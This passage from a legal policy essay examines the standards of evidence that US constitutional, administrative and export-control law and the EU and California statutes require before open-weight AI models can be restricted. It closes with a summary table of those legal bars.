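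A company also decides for itself how thoroughly to look for danger. If a regulator could block a release just because nobody had ruled out the danger, an official who disliked a developer could commission a trial too small to rule it out. The law would have to specify the threshold, level of confidence and quality of test required, because otherwise a regulator could restrict any model by saying the danger had not been ruled out.

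Turning the companies' practice into law could also make them less candid. Anthropic could admit doubt about Opus 4 with little consequence because the admission led only to its own safeguards. If such an admission automatically triggered a legal ban, the company's lawyers would have good reason to keep it out of the next report, which is the incentive Casper and colleagues describe. Independent testing would therefore matter more under such a law.

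A workable law could split the burden of producing evidence between the developer and the government. The developer of a frontier model would have to run tests of a specified quality before publishing the weights. If the results ruled out the danger, the release would go ahead. If they were inconclusive, the regulator could hold the release for a fixed period and pay for further tests. To extend the restriction after that, the government would have to show that the danger was probable enough to justify the extension, at the level of confidence the legislature had set for a restriction of that length.

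Under this arrangement, a developer could not gain by avoiding the tests, and a regulator could not block a model indefinitely by calling the evidence inconclusive. The length of the hold would be hard to choose. Cyber tests take days or weeks, so three months would usually be enough. A laboratory trial like Hong's takes much longer to run and report, so the same hold would help with biology only if researchers had recruited volunteers in advance and gave the regulator the results before publishing them.

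## What evidence the law already demands

No US federal statute sets a level of confidence for restricting open-weight models, but American and European law already require different amounts of evidence for different restrictions. In the United States, the government might need something close to proof if judges decide that weights are speech. Otherwise, Congress could ban a model without presenting any evidence of danger.

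### What Congress and federal agencies must show

American courts apply a lenient "rational basis" test to most laws that don't affect speech or other fundamental rights. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Anyone who challenges it has to rule out every conceivable reason for it. Brooks's threshold would forbid Congress to act on such speculation, so either Congress would have to adopt the threshold itself or courts would have to base it on the constitutional protection of speech.

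Federal agencies have less freedom because they can use only the powers Congress gives them. In 1978, the workplace safety agency OSHA cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Scientists knew that high doses of benzene caused leukaemia but had little evidence about doses near the old limit, so OSHA assumed that no level was safe. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside in 1980. In the leading opinion in the *Benzene* case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "more likely than not" that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

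Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions without scientific certainty, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. In 1987, OSHA adopted the same limit after a fuller risk assessment.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted evidence that fell short of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The harm from car exhausts was hard to isolate because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. But the statute covered additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the court held that a danger need not be certain to cause harm. It refused to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency applying a precautionary statute at the edge of scientific knowledge. It also held that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" could count as a danger.

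The two standards could lead to different decisions about the same model. In the earlier example, a release's chance of killing 10 million people was equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. An agency that treated any chance above 0.1% as significant would be exactly 50% confident that the risk was significant, which falls just short of "more likely than not". Under a statute like the one in *Ethyl*, the agency could also rely on the size of the possible harm, and would have a good chance of winning in court.

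*Benzene* is also hard to apply to catastrophes because Stevens's examples were about one person's chance of dying. A 2% chance of 10 million deaths gives the average person worldwide about a one in 40,000 chance of dying, which lies between his two examples. A court that looked only at individual odds could hesitate to call the risk significant, even though it implies 200,000 expected deaths.

Judges can also overturn an agency's decision for being "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it was unsure how many people would leave the belts attached. The Supreme Court held that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" did not justify the decision. An AI regulator that dropped a testing requirement just because the evidence of danger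 was unclear could lose in court for the same reason.

However, agencies don't always need good data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted a reasonable forecast based on sparse evidence and held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. Agencies must still explain how their evidence supports their decision, which is easier for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

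A court might strike down an agency's restrictions on open weights without examining the agency's evidence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance, and in 2024 that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

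### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, which can include computer code. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, publish an encryption algorithm he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it has no legal force, but other courts have adopted its reasoning.

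Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of weights and say what they mean. Weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Researchers can learn a lot by studying them, but Rozenshtein responds with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Selling padlocks is not a form of speech, even though handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it.

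Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction that stopped people from using a model at all might violate their rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. In that case the government could still restrict publication if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and went no further than necessary.

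Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, arguing that weights are data, not instructions, and that the data represent a huge collection of human speech. Paradis also argues that developers exercise editorial judgement when they choose what a model learns. A model trained only on transcripts from the conservative channel Fox News would answer differently from one trained on its liberal rival MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive activity. Paradis adds that people can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and that music is constitutionally protected even though it has no literal meaning.

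These comparisons would be persuasive against a law that punished a model for its opinions, but less so against one that applied to any model able to break into company networks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that limits on transmitting weights apply to them "because of what they do", not what they express. So even if weights are speech, judges might apply a less demanding test to a restriction based on dangerous abilities.

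*Moody* also supports Paradis less than it appears to. According to *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court? (Part One)*, almost every Justice was sceptical that the Constitution protects the use of AI tools as speech, at least when social media companies use them to select posts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein's side seems to have the better argument about restrictions based on danger, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question, so a government drafting a law would have to prepare for either ruling.

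### How much proof the speech tests require

Paradis wants judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows most clearly what this means for scientific evidence. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, citing studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down because the studies showed a correlation but did not prove that the games caused aggression. The Court said that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

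This is probably the closest American law comes to Brooks's threshold. Hong's laboratory trial would almost certainly not meet this standard as evidence for banning a model, since its results are consistent with both a substantial benefit from AI and no benefit. AISI's tests are better evidence because models completed whole attacks on simulated networks, but a court might still ask whether release would cause real attacks that would not otherwise happen. The government would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as a staged release, was not enough.

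If a law targets what weights do and limits expression only incidentally, judges would probably apply intermediate scrutiny instead. The government must show that the restriction serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a leading opinion required harms that were "real, not merely conjectural", but when the case returned in 1997, the Supreme Court gave substantial weight to Congress's own predictions. The existing cyber evidence might well meet this standard. The biology evidence is less likely to, but a short delay for testing would be much easier to defend than a ban.

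Courts can demand even less evidence when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. It said the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when trying to prevent future harm. In January 2025, the Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, relying partly on forecasts of how China might use Americans' data. Paradis accepts that restrictions on speech have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases. A government that called every AI risk a security risk could therefore weaken the protection strict scrutiny is supposed to provide.

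Judges are usually most suspicious of prior restraint, which is when the government stops speech before publication. If model weights are speech, several options in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* would be prior restraints, including a ban on wide distribution and a requirement for official approval before release. The US government lost when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it could do so only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

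An open release could cause irreparable damage, but that damage could rarely be shown to be certain, direct and immediate, because somebody would first have to misuse the model. A judge did find a similar danger great enough to justify a ban in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly banning it would damage freedom of speech. The ban lasted about six months, until other people published similar information and the government dropped the case. The dispute over open weights also involves weighing the harms of two possible errors, and a restriction could likewise become pointless once an equivalent model is available elsewhere.

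Mark and Scher argue that Stewart's test would apply if the government classified AI research as secret, but not if it restricted the release of open models. They call restrictions on release "administrative" prior restraints, a category more about fair procedure. The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film licensing. Under that ruling, a censor who wanted to stop a film had to act quickly, go to court and prove there that the Constitution did not protect the film.

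Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible even for someone who agrees with Rozenshtein. A licensing law without such protections could be struck down if the Supreme Court later decided that weights were speech. Quick decisions and a right to a court hearing would also make it harder for officials to punish a developer they disliked.

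But if courts treated weights as speech, the protections would limit how long a regulator could wait for evidence. In a 1971 case about customs officers seizing obscene photographs, the Supreme Court allowed the government 14 days to start court proceedings and another 60 to finish them. A three-month hold for cyber tests is slightly longer than those 74 days. A hold long enough for a new laboratory trial would be much harder to defend.

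Disclosure duties raise their own speech problem because they force developers to say something. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that require a speaker to say something specific, and intermediate scrutiny to rules on commercial speech. They are more lenient still when a law requires disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information in advertising and similar settings. Judges might extend that leniency to a duty to publish test scores but not to a duty to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk. If they consider the required report to be speech but not the model weights, the mildest restriction on a developer could face a stricter legal test than a ban on releasing weights.

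### Export controls and published weights

American export rules currently do not cover technology or software that has been "published", which means made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Open weights with no limits on redistribution meet this definition as soon as they are online, whatever the model can do.

The Biden administration kept this exemption when it created the first export control on weights in January 2025. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts this at roughly double the computing used for the most advanced models of the time. The Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions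 Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also exempted closed models above the limit if they were weaker than the best open model.

That second exemption was a test of marginal risk, since restricting exports of a closed model's weights achieves little if foreigners can download a better model. But the exemption for published weights applied even to an open model far more capable than any before it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that developers could escape the control by publishing their weights, so the rule gave them a reason to take an irreversible step. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

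Commerce could close this gap by keeping weights above a certain level of dangerous ability under export control even after someone posts them online. It did this in 2020 for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make the main parts of a gun. Developers would probably challenge a rule for weights under the First Amendment, and the rule would have to apply before publication to be of much use.

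Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Unpublished weights are an obvious place for a control, because the developer can still keep them private. Chips and rented computing are another, because a developer needs them to train the next model. Controls on either could work without recalling weights that have already been published. But a control on computing power affects harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so it is hard to justify with evidence about one particular release.

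The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's closed models shows how little public evidence an export control can require. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for the directive. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other let Commerce require a licence where there was an "unacceptable risk" that an item would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the directive covered all foreign persons worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

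The two sides also disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that former White House adviser David Sacks said a way around Fable's safeguards enabled a "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the workaround exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

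A customer sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. For years, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. But the export control statute exempts decisions like the directive from ordinary review for arbitrariness, so they are hard to challenge just because the evidence is weak. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

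The federal government stopped worldwide access to two hosted models without publishing its evidence, but its export rules do not cover the weights of an equally capable model once somebody has published them. The law is stricter on hosted models, where a mistake is easy to reverse, than on published weights, where it is permanent. One reason is that the exemption for published material predates modern AI and was meant to protect the free exchange of information.

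### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

The newest AI statutes usually start with the computing power used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is an exception. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its abilities and number of users.

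The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if their model is labelled as posing systemic risk. Developers of models with that label, open or closed, must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

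A stronger measure needs stronger evidence. The Commission can ask a developer to take specific steps against a risk if an official evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". That last power would do little about weights people had already downloaded. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties and fine developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *Open Weights, Open Questions*).

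California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess these models before release, and could not have released one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify how likely the harm had to be or how confident anyone had to be in the estimate.

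Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He did not ask for proof of harm before any regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but imposes lighter duties.

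SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. These duties apply to open and closed models, but the state cannot block a release because of what the developer reports. Brooks's concession on transparency would allow most of this.

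Computing power is weak evidence of danger. The EU and California set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and researchers have not found that models become dangerous at either one. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch. Computing thresholds are especially poor at identifying dangerous modifications. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards can cost a few thousand dollars, which would buy far less than a third of the computing used to train a frontier model.

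A compute threshold is much easier to defend as a trigger for gathering evidence than as a trigger for a ban. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Suppose one in 100 models above a threshold is dangerous, and the costs are those in the earlier example. Banning every model above the threshold would lose $7 billion per model on average, while testing each one first would gain about $0.3 billion, so a threshold this accurate would justify testing but not a ban.

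The EU statute mostly uses its threshold to decide who must test a model. SB 53 does too, but it imposes no consequence on a developer that publishes an alarming result and then releases the weights. Bommasani and colleagues were right that no solid evidence supported these thresholds, but their criticism is more serious when a threshold decides who may publish a model than when it decides who must test one.

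### The federal review and the exclusion of open weights

The voluntary federal review created in June 2026 also determines which models are tested, but it reportedly excludes American open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the day after officials briefed large technology companies on the plan. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, described a review limited to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities. Those people expected it to include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought open-weight models might be reviewed later if there were a breakthrough in their development.

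The framework is still unpublished, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that one of the unanswered questions is which models it covers. Conner also calls the review "de facto" licensing. A company can legally decline to take part, but it may remember what happened to Anthropic in June. Because participation is officially voluntary, the government can ask for it without meeting any standard of evidence.

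MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the reasons closed models need government oversight also apply to open ones. His example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. As of August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for that decision to free Meta from testing the model as rigorously as a closed one.

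MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail, open or closed, and argues that it could be enforced. Most people get open weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban would achieve nothing. His comparison with gun control is weaker, because model weights, unlike guns, can be copied almost for free, and the groups most likely to cause a catastrophe would be among the most determined to find a copy.

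There is a reasonable case for reviewing closed models first, because their results give early warning about open ones. That would justify exempting open models weaker than those already reviewed, but not exempting all open models. Test results would matter most for an open model at the frontier, since the government could not act on them after release. Excluding such models also leaves officials knowing less about them, which would make a rule requiring confident evidence even harder to satisfy.

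The table lists the evidence the law now requires for the main restrictions. Where the courts have not decided whether weights are speech, it gives the requirement for both possibilities.

| Restriction | Legal bar | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review | None | Nobody has to prove anything |
| Safety reports under California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; no finding of danger | The developer reports its own findings; the state must prove a violation before a court imposes a penalty |
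| Testing under the EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | The developer tests the model, or shows that it is an exception |
| EU request for specific steps against a risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an official evaluation | The Commission must support its concern |
| US agency rule under a statute like the one in *Benzene* | Significant risk more likely than not | The agency must show the risk |
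| US agency rule under a statute like the one in *Ethyl* | Reasoned judgement on uncertain evidence, including the size of the harm | The agency must explain its judgement |
| Licence before release, if weights are speech | Prompt decision and court review | The government must justify a refusal in court |
| Ban by Congress, if weights are not speech | Any conceivable rational reason | The challenger must rule out every such reason |
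| Ban by Congress, if weights are speech and the law targets what they do | Real harm and an important interest, with some deference to forecasts | The government must justify the ban |
| Ban by Congress, if weights are speech and strict scrutiny applies | Compelling interest, narrow tailoring and more than ambiguous proof | The government must justify the ban and bears the risk of uncertainty |
| Export control on unpublished weights | A national security judgement, with little court review | Commerce must identify a legal power; the developer must apply for a licence |
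| Export control on published weights | Outside the current rules | Commerce would first have to change the exemption |
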